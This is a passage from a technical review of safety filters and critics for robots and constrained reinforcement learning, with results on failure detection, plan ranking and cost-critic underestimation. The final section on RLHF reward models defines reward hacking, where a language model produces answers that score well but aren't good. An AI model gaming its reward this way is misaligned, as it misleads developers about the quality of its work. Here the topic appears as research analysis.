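Two images almost never have the same latent, so the researchers group similar latents and similar actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell contains 50 safe cases and no hazards, another contains 40 safe cases and 1 hazard, and a third contains 10 safe cases and 20 hazards. The overlap is (40 + 10)/100, or 50%.

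The overlap is a lower bound on needless refusals for any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard in the data. Such a filter must refuse every cell that contains a hazard, including the safe cases in it. Refusing only those cells achieves the bound. In the example, accepting the single hazard in the second cell would reduce the refusals from 50% to 10%, so the measure is sensitive to isolated hazards. It also depends on cell size. A filter with a trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

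Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in their maze, where a ball must avoid the walls and a block:

- The first trains a classifier on the latent of an existing world model, which had no safety labels in its training.
- The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training, so that the planner and the filter can share one latent.
- The third leaves the world model alone and trains a separate encoder for the filter on the safety labels only.

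The planner was the same in every run, and all three filters had a threshold calibrated to miss at most 2% of hazards.

| Filter's input | Overlap | Safe actions refused (logged data) | Goals reached | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| World model's latent | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Latent trained jointly with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 1% |
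| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 7% |

The filter with the separate encoder halved the needless refusals, and the ball reached as many goals as it did with no filter. This filter also had the most collisions of the three, nearly all of them with walls. The other two had fewer partly because they often stopped the ball before it had gone far. The best filter therefore depends on how bad a collision is compared with an unfinished trip.

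To find out what each latent had lost, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. The same push was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's latent made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent almost entirely. The filter with the jointly trained latent told the two scenes apart in 10% of the pairs, and the one with the separate encoder did so in 86%.

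A latent can also contain the right information in a form that is hard to use. When the researchers gave the same type of classifier the exact positions and speeds, including the block's position, it refused 26% of the safe actions in the logged data, more than with the separate encoder, although no safety information was missing.

The results come from one simulated maze and one type of world model. Besides the difference in training targets, the separate encoder had a different architecture and a latent of 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two designs. The comparison shows that a representation good enough for planning can be poor for filtering, but it does not isolate the effect of the training target.

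### The case for general prediction

A target designed for one task or hazard may be of little use for another. In projection-to-state safety, the error of (0, 1) is harmless when the only barrier function has the gradient (1, 0). If engineers add a second limit whose barrier function has the gradient (0, 1), the same error changes that function's rate of change by one unit. A model trained only for the first limit may not have learned to avoid that error, whereas a generally accurate model would work for both limits.

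Wei and colleagues review these remedies and object that a model trained for one decision usually has biases that suit that decision, and it isn't clear whether those biases help or hurt elsewhere. Engineers can, by contrast, reuse a model that predicts its surroundings well for any task in the situations it covers. A model trained for one decision is also harder to inspect and repair, because its departures from reality may be part of what makes it work.

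The two kinds of target become more alike as the number of uses grows. In value equivalence, each additional policy and value function rules out some models, until only the true one remains. Training on many tasks may also help directly. Wei and colleagues describe TD-MPC, a system that learned from 80 tasks by predicting values, rewards and latents together. After fine-tuning on new tasks, it performed almost twice as well as the same kind of system trained from scratch. Its developers did not examine its model's accuracy, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

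How well a safety target transfers also depends on what changes. Because He and colleagues learn the safety function separately from the task objective, engineers can keep it when the robot gets a new task with the same limits. The walking robot's correction, δ, depends on the controller, so it has to be learned again whenever the controller changes. Shi and colleagues' action prediction isn't tied to a particular goal or hazard, but success with unseen appearances was still only 13.4% with it and 4.2% without it.

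The separate safety encoder is a compromise. The planner keeps its general world model and only the filter's part has to change for a new hazard, but that part needs new labels. In the maze, the labels came from 3,000 episodes of random pushes, in which about 17% of the recorded actions led to a collision. A real robot would need a simulator or some other safe source of such data.

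## Do better failure detectors prevent more robot failures?

Only some better failure detectors prevent more robot failures, and experiments with robots help explain why. In a simulator, a researcher can save the state, try an action, restore the state and try another. Unlike an ordinary log, this shows which of the available actions are safe.

Bolla used this method to find out what a safety model has to get right. The simulated robot arms ran *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their output is partly random, so running a model several times in the same situation gives several candidate plans.

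### A filter with a perfect model

Each plan covers half a second, and the robot executes half of it before the VLA model makes a new one. Bolla's filter first simulates the plan the robot would have followed anyway. If this plan breaks no safety limit, the robot executes it. Otherwise the filter simulates 15 more plans and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also simulates two fallbacks, which lift the gripper by about 2 cm, and uses one if it leads to fewer violations. Violations include pushing bystander objects, contact forces above 200 newtons, and tilting a carried object too far.

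Bolla tested eight combinations of a VLA model and a set of tasks. The filter raised the share of safe episodes in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. Across 2,627 pairs of episodes, it made 477 unsafe episodes safe and 12 safe ones unsafe. The largest gain came from three kitchen tasks, mostly from one task that Bolla chose after an exploratory run.

This agrees with the accuracy view, since a perfect model did make a good filter. But the filter is too slow for a real robot. The robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second, and when the first plan is unsafe, the simulations take 5 to 8 seconds on Bolla's hardware. A practical filter therefore needs a faster model, such as a learned critic.

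### Critics that detect danger but can't choose

Bolla trained six safety critics on simulator labels for all 16 plans at 46,202 decisions. Five received the plan along with object positions, camera images or the VLA model's internal features, and the sixth received only the state. On new layouts, the first five had a pooled AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864. The sixth matched the best of them, at 0.864, without seeing the plan.

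Bolla measured within-state ranking by computing the AUROC over the 16 plans at each *contested* decision, one that offers both safe and unsafe plans, and averaging the results. The five critics scored 0.551 to 0.560, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. When the first plan at a contested decision was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe plan 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random choice. Even the critic that had the exact position of every object ranked poorly, so information missing from the images can't fully explain the poor rankings.

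Models that predict the future did no better. A learned dynamics model had a within-decision AUROC of 0.571, and a latent world model scored slightly below 0.5. Bolla also tested Cosmos Policy, which generates video of what will happen next. Its predictions of where disturbed objects would end up had a median error of 6.5 mm, compared with 5.8 mm for predicting that nothing would move.

These results support the view that developers measure the wrong quantity. Someone who chose a critic by pooled AUROC could easily pick the one that can't compare plans at all. But the results don't show that the critics rank plans poorly because of what they were trained to predict.

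Another possible explanation is that only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) were contested. In the rest, all 16 plans had the same label, so a critic could get them right without looking at the plan.

Bolla tried several changes to the critics' training. A loss function that directly rewards correct ranking left the within-decision AUROC almost unchanged (−0.007). Giving contested decisions more weight, or training on them alone, made no measurable difference. Using all the contested decisions instead of a quarter of them improved the ranking slightly but did not detectably increase how often the critics picked safe plans. This is weak evidence that more varied contested situations would help more than a new loss function.

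### Errors of a few millimetres

Bolla also tested how accurate the model's input has to be, by shifting the objects in the filter's copy of the simulation. At a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still detected unsafe first plans with an AUROC of 0.95. But the rate at which it then picked a safe plan fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% by chance. The candidate plans come from the same VLA model in the same situation, so they probably differ by small distances that such an error can hide.

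When the filter controlled the robot, a median error of 3.18 mm removed 70% of the safety gain on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and 34% on the longer LIBERO-10 tasks. Part of the loss occurred because a large enough error made it look as though the robot had already pushed an object past the 5 mm limit, and the filter then couldn't flag a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

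The median error did not predict how well a filter would work. Bolla trained a network to read object positions from camera images. Its median error was 0.56 mm for objects the robot was not supposed to touch. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 percentage points larger with artificial errors of nearly the same median (0.53 mm) than with this network. The difference lies partly in the largest errors, since one in ten of the network's errors exceeded 3.4 mm, compared with about 1 mm for the artificial errors. The network also made larger errors on the objects the robot was handling, and at a quarter of decisions these errors made it look as if a limit had already been broken.

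This supports the strict version of the accuracy view, which requires a uniform bound on the error.

### How much the fallback contributes

Bolla ran the ranking and the fallbacks separately for one of the VLA models, π0.5. The table shows the resulting gains in the share of safe episodes, in percentage points.

| Version of the filter | LIBERO-Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallbacks | 11.5 | 23.5 |
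| Ranking only | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| Fallbacks only | 10.7 | 20.0 |

Lifting the gripper therefore achieved most of the gain without ranking the VLA model's other plans. On LIBERO-10, however, it lowered task success by 7 points, compared with 5 for the full filter.

Ranking candidate plans can't help when none of them is safe. Bolla found no safe plan among 64 candidates in 43% of the LIBERO-Spatial decisions where the first plan was unsafe, and in 44% of such decisions on LIBERO-10.

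These results make ranking the VLA model's own plans within a state less important than the critics' poor scores suggest. But they don't show that a detector with an automatic reflex would be enough, because the fallback-only version still used the exact simulator to compare actions within one state, namely the first plan and each fallback.

Even with the same safety model, the number of collisions can also depend on what the filter does after it refuses an action. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a critic that takes instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle". In a simulated task where an arm had to move a block past obstacles, the arm collided in 76% of the 50 test scenes without a filter. The rate fell to 60% when the filter replaced refused actions with the output of a learned safe policy, and to 46% when it searched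 for an acceptable action close to the refused one. In a wiping task, though, the learned safe policy had a lower collision rate (38%) than the search for a nearby action (48%).

Some of the collisions happened after the filter had detected the danger. When two obstacles stood close together, the replacement action sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. Better detection alone wouldn't prevent these collisions.

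### Learned rankings that improve task success

Other experiments show that a small network can learn to choose between a VLA model's plans, at least when the aim is to complete the task. In *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded a VLA model's attempts at each task and labelled every step with the attempt's final success or failure. They trained a network on these labels to score plans, and at each decision the robot executed whichever of two candidate plans scored better.

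On three tasks with a real robot, the average success rate rose from 44.7% to 67.3%. In simulation, the success rate was 82.3% with the network, 78.8% with a single plan and 77.5% with a random choice between two plans. A random choice has the same distribution as a single plan, so the last two figures differ only by chance. The gain came from the network's ranking, not from having more candidates.

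The network learned this from ordinary attempts, without seeing several actions tried in the same state, which weakens any claim that ranking always requires such data. But Hsieh and colleagues measured task success, and a robot can complete its task while knocking over an unrelated object. Their results therefore don't show that the same method would learn to rank plans by safety.

*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) weights training towards the states where the choice of action matters most. It estimates this from how much the VLA model's candidate plans differ in the model's internal representation. The plans are nearly alike while an arm moves through free space, but they diverge just before it grasps an object. This weighting raised task success by up to 13.6% over taking a single plan, and by up to 3.4% over the best rival method.

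Bolla's reweighting did not produce a similar improvement for safety. One possible reason is that Bolla had few contested decisions to emphasise. Another is that plans can differ in many ways without differing in safety.

### Failure classifiers and filters on the same vision model

In 2025, Tabbara and colleagues compared vision models to find out whether a good failure classifier implies a good filter. They used several image encoders, or *backbones*. Most had already been trained on large image collections, but one, WM-R, was trained together with the world model for the task. On each backbone, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise failures and, separately, a safety critic for a filter. They did this once with the backbone frozen and once while fine-tuning it, which lets it change during training.

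The test with the most precise labels used a simulated Dubins car, which moves at constant speed, and had it steer around two obstacles. The table shows how closely each classifier's output correlated with the true distance to the nearest obstacle, and how many steps per episode the car spent in the failure set with each filter. Without a filter, it spent 8.18 steps there.

| Backbone | Correlation, frozen | Violations, frozen | Correlation, fine-tuned | Violations, fine-tuned |
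|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.974 | 8.76 | 0.966 | 5.50 |
| R3M | 0.963 | 8.44 | 0.942 | 7.90 |
| VC1 | 0.958 | 8.92 | 0.956 | 7.26 |
| WM-R | 0.935 | 4.66 | 0.978 | 4.50 |

With frozen backbones, the backbone with the worst of these four classifiers had the best filter. Frozen ResNet's classifier had the highest correlation, but its filter was no better than having no filter. With fine-tuning, the four classifiers rank in the same order as their filters, as the accuracy view predicts. But fine-tuning also cut ResNet's violations by more than a third, even though its classifier became slightly worse.

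These results come from only 50 episodes per filter. The difference between 8.76 and 8.18 violations is 29 steps over 50 episodes, which one or two bad episodes could produce. The filter also never used the classifier, because in this task the critic learned from the simulator's true distances. The comparison tests whether a backbone that is good for detection is also good for filtering, not whether a better classifier would improve a filter that uses it.

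A second task comes closer to testing that. A simulated humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. The simulator reported only whether a collision had occurred, so the critic learned from a classifier's output. Among the fine-tuned backbones, ResNet's classifier correlated most strongly with the failure labels (0.620), but its filter had 5.30 violations per episode, compared with 4.98 without a filter. DINO-CLS's classifier had the weakest correlation (0.449), and its filter had the fewest violations (0.42). The backbone continued to change while the critic trained, so the classifier and filter again had different final networks.

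One explanation is that the classifiers only have to recognise the failure set, whereas a filter has to recognise the unsafe set. Tabbara and colleagues plotted the unsafe set that the critic had learned with the DINO backbone. It matched the true set poorly when the backbone was frozen and much better when it was fine-tuned. Violations fell from 9.80 to 2.58 with fine-tuning. This supports the accuracy view if developers measure the accuracy of the reachability value rather than that of the failure classifier.

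A classifier can also be a poor training target because it separates the two classes too sharply. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows this for another Dubins car. When the safety margin was learned as a classifier, the resulting values were almost flat, and all the sampled actions appeared about equally safe. With a smoother margin, roughly half of the actions appeared less safe. This is direct evidence that the choice of training target can affect how actions in the same state are ranked.

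### When more data improve both

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found a case in which the failure classifier and the safety value improved together. Their filter learns inside a world model, which can make absurd predictions about situations missing from its training data. In one example, a car drove into an unfamiliar danger zone, and the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

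The UNISafe method treats unfamiliar situations as failures. It uses several networks to predict the next latent state and marks a transition as unfamiliar when their predictions disagree strongly. Conformal calibration sets the threshold for disagreement. UNISafe then uses a reachability calculation to search for actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar transitions.

To test the effect of the training data, the researchers used a Dubins car that had to avoid a round obstacle. Every training set contained 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered the unsafe set, plus a varying number of random trajectories that sometimes did. They scored the safety value by its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states.

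| Random trajectories | Failure classifier's accuracy | Safety value, ordinary filter | Safety value, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 90% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 91% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 89% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

For the ordinary filter, the two measures rose together, except at 100 trajectories, where both dipped. UNISafe helped most when the classifier was weak and made no difference once the data covered the obstacle well.

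This is the best evidence here that a better failure detector goes with a better safety value. But the random trajectories were also the only ones that showed the car in danger, and the researchers never improved the classifier while keeping the data the same. The experiment therefore supports the importance of the data at least as much as the importance of the classifier's accuracy.

With 50 random trajectories, UNISafe raised the balanced accuracy from 84% to 94%. Over about 10,000 starting states from which safety was possible, the share of runs in which the car stayed safe barely changed, from 98% to 97%. That average hid almost all of the benefit in difficult starts. Among 181 starts in which the car was pointing towards the obstacle, the share rose from 63% to 82%.

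In another test, which compared ways of recognising unfamiliar situations, two methods gave safety values with nearly equal balanced accuracy (93.0% and 92.9%), but the car stayed safe in 93.8% of runs with one and 76.9% with the other. The safer method mistook 2.8% of unsafe states for safe ones, while the other mistook 12.3%. Their balanced accuracies were still close because the less safe method rejected fewer safe states. This fits the margin argument, in which only overestimates of safety lead to failures.

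A filter's effect also depended on the nominal policy. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The ordinary filter, trained on data collected with one policy, reduced that policy's failure rate from 41% to 30%. The same filter raised the failure rate of a policy trained in a different way from 44% to 51%. With UNISafe, the two policies failed in 20% and 15% of runs, although 28% of the second policy's runs ended in neither success nor failure. A score measured once for the filter's model could not have predicted both of the ordinary filter's results, which supports the data view.

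### Vision-language models that miss failures

Developers could avoid collecting failure labels by asking a general vision-language model whether an image shows a failure. Tabbara and colleagues (2026) tested eleven such models on 250 images of failures and 250 without one. A failure meant that the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to avoid.

Five of the models recognised at least 98% of the non-failures but less than 10% of the failures. Two of these, Cosmos v3 Super and Qwen3-VL-8B, labelled every image as a non-failure. The best model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of non-failures and 56.4% of failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B had the opposite bias, recognising 85.6% of failures but only 35.6% of non-failures.

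If only 2% of the images had shown failures, the two models that never reported a failure would have been more accurate (98%) than Gemini (about 94%).

The researchers also showed the models pairs of images and asked which was safer. GPT-5.5 did best, with 65.2% correct, followed by Gemini with 57.8%, so the best detector was not the best at comparing images. Several models scored about 50% because they nearly always gave the same answer, whichever image came first. However, the models compared two situations rather than two actions in the same situation.

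The class bias supports the accuracy view because these models miss the cases that matter most. The test provides less evidence about training data, since the researchers did not train any of the models on robot failures. They concluded the models were not reliable enough to define failures for a filter, and used distances from the simulator instead.

### An experiment that would separate the three views

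These studies usually change several things at once, or change one thing without measuring its effect on real failures. Bolla's simulator would allow a cleaner test because it can label every candidate plan. Researchers could train eight critics, covering all combinations of three choices:

- a small or a large network;
- the present 1,641 contested decisions or ten times as many different ones;
- an ordinary loss or one that rewards correct ranking within a state.

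All eight critics should train on the same number of labelled plans. The contested decisions in the smaller data set should be repeated until they make up the same share as in the larger one. Otherwise, critics trained on the larger set might improve because they see contested decisions more often, rather than because they see a greater variety of them. Collecting ten times as many contested decisions at the natural rate would take about 460,000 decisions in total, but methods that search for states near the edge of the unsafe set might need fewer.

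Each critic would then choose the robot's plans in the same set of episodes. If the larger network prevented more failures on the same data, that would support the accuracy view. If adding new contested decisions prevented more failures, that would support the data view, and if the ranking loss did, that would support the view that critics learn the wrong quantity. All combinations should be tested because the ranking loss may help only when the data contain enough contested decisions, which would explain why the loss made no difference in Bolla's study.

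The researchers should run the episodes without fallbacks first, because lifting the gripper prevented so many failures that it could hide differences between critics. If two critics lead to different outcomes in 10% of episodes and one is safer by 5 percentage points, about 310 paired episodes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing all eight critics would take about 2,500 episodes, fewer than Bolla ran with the exact simulator.

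## Does a cost model stay accurate once a policy is trained against it?

A cost model often becomes less accurate when a policy learns from it, because the policy moves towards actions whose cost the model underestimates. In most of the robot experiments so far, the policy was fixed and a critic vetoed or ranked its proposals. Reinforcement learning can also use the critic's scores to train the policy itself to act safely.

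### Constrained reinforcement learning

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, every step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 when a robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a *cost limit* d. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, write the task as

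maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) and J_C(π) are the expected discounted sums of rewards and costs when policy π acts. The limit applies to the average, so a policy can satisfy it and still touch hazards. Their experiments use a limit of 25 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

A *cost critic* Q_C(s, a) is a safety critic that predicts the total future cost, and a reward critic Q_R(s, a) does the same for reward. Many algorithms train the policy to choose actions with a high value of

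Q_R(s, a) − λ(Q_C(s, a) − d).

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. If λ is 2, an action with a reward of 10 and a cost of 3 is as good as one with a reward of 6 and a cost of 1, because both are left with 4. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below the limit, but never lets λ fall below zero.

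Underestimating cost makes a particular action look safer than it is, and it can also lower λ, the weight of the cost penalty on every action. If the limit is 25, the policy's true cost is 30 and the critic predicts 22, an algorithm that sets λ from the critic's prediction will lower λ when it should raise it.

A filter's critic scores actions that the nominal policy chose for other reasons, so an error matters only if the policy happens to propose an action the critic misjudges. When a policy is trained against the critic, each update makes actions with a low predicted cost more likely, even when the prediction is wrong. Most of these algorithms keep retraining the critic on the policy's latest experience, which can correct an underestimate, but only after the policy has taken the costly action.

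### How an optimiser selects errors

Suppose 16 actions all have a true cost of 1.0, and the critic's predictions have independent random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The critic is unbiased, and a test on randomly chosen actions would confirm this. But the lowest of the 16 predictions averages about 0.65, because it has the lowest error, while the true cost of that action is still 1.0. With 100 actions, the lowest prediction averages about 0.50, and with 1,000 it averages about 0.35.

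Now suppose the critic accepts only actions with a predicted cost below 0.8. If a policy proposes one of the 16 actions without regard to the critic, the critic wrongly accepts it 16% of the time. If the policy has learned to propose the action with the lowest predicted cost, that rate rises to 94%, even though the critic and the threshold are the same. A filter that replaces refused actions with the one that has the lowest predicted cost selects for the critic's errors in the same way.

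Selection does less harm when the differences between the actions' true costs are large compared with the critic's errors. If the standard deviation is 1.0 for the true costs and still 0.2 for the errors, the critic underestimates the cost of the action with the lowest predicted cost by only about 0.07 on average, and that action's true cost is usually among the lowest.

The underestimate can also accumulate, because critics usually learn from their own predictions about the next state. Suppose every action costs 1.0 at each step and the discount factor is 0.9, so the true total is 10. Suppose also that the critic's target is 1 plus 0.9 times the lowest of 16 noisy predictions, and that the lowest is on average 0.353 below the mean. The critic's average prediction then settles where Q = 1 + 0.9(Q − 0.353), which is about 6.8. This is almost a third below the true cost, although the noise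 at each step is small and unbiased.

Researchers have known since the early 1990s that an algorithm that seeks high rewards overestimates them. Similarly, an algorithm that seeks low costs underestimates them. Gao and colleagues argue that this also happens when a policy moves gradually towards lower predicted costs instead of explicitly picking the minimum.

### Measured errors in cost critics

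Gao and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using the cost critics of two established algorithms, Constrained Policy Optimization and PID Lagrangian. They compared the predicted cost at various states with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In several environments, both critics consistently and substantially underestimated the cost during training.

The study's own method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the policy recently visited and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It raises this extra cost when the critic predicts lower costs than those observed in the policy's own trajectories, and lowers it when the critic predicts higher ones. In four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the methods it was compared with, with similar or higher rewards. Its critic's error also approached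 zero. The study shows the errors and costs as training curves and does not give a count of violations.

These curves show that the error and the violations fell together, but MICE gives the policy an additional incentive to avoid dangerous places. Another experiment in the study shows that simply making the critic more pessimistic is not enough. When the researchers replaced the memory-based penalty with a constant, the policy earned less reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises the critic's estimate for every action by the same amount, so it doesn't correct the critic's ranking of the actions in a given state.

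*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) also plots the critic's error alongside the costs. It studies *off-policy* algorithms, which reuse experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy. In five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, the critics underestimated cost early in training, when the policies also exceeded the limit. With the paper's method, COX-Q, the error later approached zero and the cost fell below the limit.

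An untrained policy also behaves badly for other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the critic caused the violations. But changing how the policy explored made little difference in these tasks. The researchers conclude that underestimation, not exploration, is the main obstacle when costs are sparse, meaning most steps have none.

COX-Q's safeguard against dangerous exploration depends on the critic too. The algorithm tries actions with higher predicted reward only if the predicted cost stays within the limit. If the limit is 10 and the critic predicts a cost of 7, the algorithm allows an exploratory action that adds 3. But if the true cost is already 9, that action raises it to 12, which is over the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan acknowledge that the safeguard doesn't work well when the critic is unreliable, especially early in training.

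They also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator that assigned a cost of 10 to a collision, leaving the road or a severe traffic violation. The cost limit was 0.01, which allows about one such event in 1,000 trips if we ignore discounting. In 2,000 test trips per scenario, COX-Q had 99 collisions when overtaking, 12 at an intersection and 21 at a T-junction. CAL, an earlier method with pessimistic cost estimates, had 186, 23 and 36. COX-Q was safer but still far above the limit. Each method had only one training run, and the methods explore differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better critic.

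### Setting the price from real costs

One way to limit the damage is to set λ without using the critic. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) computes λ from the total costs of recent episodes. If the policy's real cost is 30 and the limit is 25, λ rises even if the critic predicts 22.

Their method, SL-SAC, also guards against unusually bad outcomes. Its critic predicts the whole distribution of future costs, and the policy is trained to lower the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the highest-cost outcomes. For example, if nine episodes in ten cost 0 and one costs 100, the mean is 10, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is 100.

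The critic's error can be much larger in the tail of worst outcomes. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root mean squared error over the whole distribution is δ, the CVaR of the worst fraction ε is off by at most δ/√ε. For the worst 4% of outcomes, this bound is 5δ.

SL-SAC kept the average cost below the limit of 25 in all ten benchmark tasks, and had the lowest or tied for the lowest cost in seven. Another CVaR method, WCSAC, sets λ from its critic's estimate and exceeded the limit in one task. The two methods also differ in their reward critics, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from SL-SAC's new way of setting λ.

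Setting λ from real costs corrects only part of the problem. If the critic underestimates the cost of every action by 8, the ranking of actions doesn't change, and λ is adjusted using the true total cost. But if the critic underestimates the cost of only one action by 8, the policy still chooses that action too often. Raising λ makes the policy more cautious overall but doesn't correct the ranking.

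### The price of pessimism

A common remedy for underestimation is to train two cost critics and use the higher prediction for each action. In the example with 16 equal actions, if the two critics' errors are independent, this raises the lowest predicted cost from an average of 0.65 to about 0.83, which is still below the true cost of 1.0. It also raises the average prediction for a randomly chosen action to 1.11. The predicted cost is therefore too high for most actions but still too low for the one the policy favors.

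Gao and colleagues tested this remedy in two navigation tasks. It reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, and the policies kept to the limit less well than with MICE. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to correlation between the two networks, but the example shows that some error can remain without any.

Pessimism can also keep the policy from doing its task well. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) found that an algorithm with a single cost critic exceeded a speed limit with three of four simulated robots. Two methods with pessimistic critics were safer but learned more slowly. In harder navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10, these two methods avoided risks that the limit allowed. They had almost no cost but earned much less reward than the paper's own method, which also stayed below or close to the limit.

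Results from two of Keswani and colleagues' tasks show that the tradeoff varies. In the first, a robot has to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards. In the second, a four-legged robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. The cost limit is 25 in both. WCSAC and SL-SAC use pessimistic cost estimates based on CVaR, while the other three methods limit the expected cost.

| Method | Goal task: reward | Goal task: cost | Running task: reward | Running task: cost |
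|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2,846 | 10.6 |
| SL-SAC | 11.0 | 16.9 | 3,104 | 3.6 |
| SACLag | 15.0 | 20.0 | 1,707 | 13.7 |
| TD3PID | 16.4 | 17.4 | 2,948 | 40.5 |
| TD3Lag | 22.8 | 29.2 | 1,613 | 23.9 |

In the goal task, WCSAC incurred only an eighth of the permitted cost and earned about a third as much reward as TD3PID, which also stayed within the limit. In the running task, SL-SAC had both the highest reward and the lowest cost. These results are averages over five training runs, and some varied widely between runs.

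The *COP-Q* study suggests a reason pessimism sometimes hurts so much. Suppose one critic gives an action a safety value of 10 and a reward value of 4, while another gives it 6 and 8. A method that takes the lower estimate of each quantity gets a total of 6 + 4 = 10, although both critics' totals are 14. COP-Q keeps the pessimistic safety estimate but makes the reward estimate less pessimistic when, as here, the critic with the higher safety value gives the lower reward value.

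This made a large difference for a simulated humanoid that had to move forward without falling. It fell in 912 and 970 of 1,000 test episodes with the two separately pessimistic designs, compared with 31 for COP-Q. Those designs did not produce a safe policy because the robot never learned to walk well. For a four-legged robot, which rarely falls, all the methods had similar results.

COP-Q's advantage disappeared when the safety signal showed only whether the robot was upright, and training became unstable for two robots. Falls are rare once a robot can walk, so the critics' estimates vary too little for COP-Q to measure how their disagreements are related. Many real safety costs are also rare yes-or-no events.

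### Low average error and high regret

These experiments measured the critic's error on the policy's own states. A developer who has only a fixed data set knows the average error on that data, which can be low even when errors in rare cases are large, as in the braking example. When a policy is trained against the model, such errors can lead to high *regret*, meaning that the trained policy does much worse than the best available one.

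Suppose one action makes up 0.1% of the data and its cost is 10 higher than the best action's. A model that underestimates that cost by slightly more than 10, and is exact everywhere else, has an average error of about 0.01. But a policy that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost will always pick this one, so its regret is 10, about a thousand times the average error.

A general bound holds for a single decision. Let p be the probability of the least common action in the data, and let ε be the model's average absolute error on that data. The error for any one action is at most ε/p, since a larger one would by itself push the average above ε. The true cost of the action with the lowest predicted cost is therefore at most 2ε/p higher than that of the best action.

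So a low enough average error guarantees low regret if every action appears in the data. But no average error above zero is low enough for every data set, because p can always be smaller. In a task with many steps, the same reasoning applies to whole sequences of actions, and most sequences are extremely rare in the data.

Limiting how much more common the policy can make any action, as Prinster and colleagues do, also helps. If the policy takes each action at most k times as often as it appears in the data, the cost model's average error on the policy's actions is at most kε. Developers of language models use a weaker restriction, a penalty on the *KL divergence* between the trained model and the original. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few actions can become much more common without changing it much. For example, if the misjudged action rises from 0.1%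 to 5% of choices and all others fall in proportion, it becomes 50 times as common, but the KL divergence is only 0.15. The cost model's average error on the policy's actions then rises from 0.01 to about 0.5.

### Reward models for language models

The same question arises when developers train a language model with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Benchmarks measure how often the reward model gives the better answer a higher score. *Reward hacking* occurs when the language model finds answers that score well but aren't good.

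*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even perfect benchmark accuracy does not guarantee fast learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly equal scores to those the language model is likely to write, the language model gets almost no signal about which to prefer.

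According to the theorem, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the scores that the reward model gives to the initial model's answers. If v falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. The researchers prove this bound for very small training steps and exact gradients. For a simpler type of policy, they also prove that an almost completely inaccurate reward model can raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one.

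They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against six reward models, using a seventh, high-quality reward model to measure the true reward. One of the six ranked answers perfectly but gave them very similar scores. The true reward rose more slowly with this reward model than with less accurate ones. Across the six, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores. The gain's correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the language model's own answers and −0.51 on answers from a standard data set.

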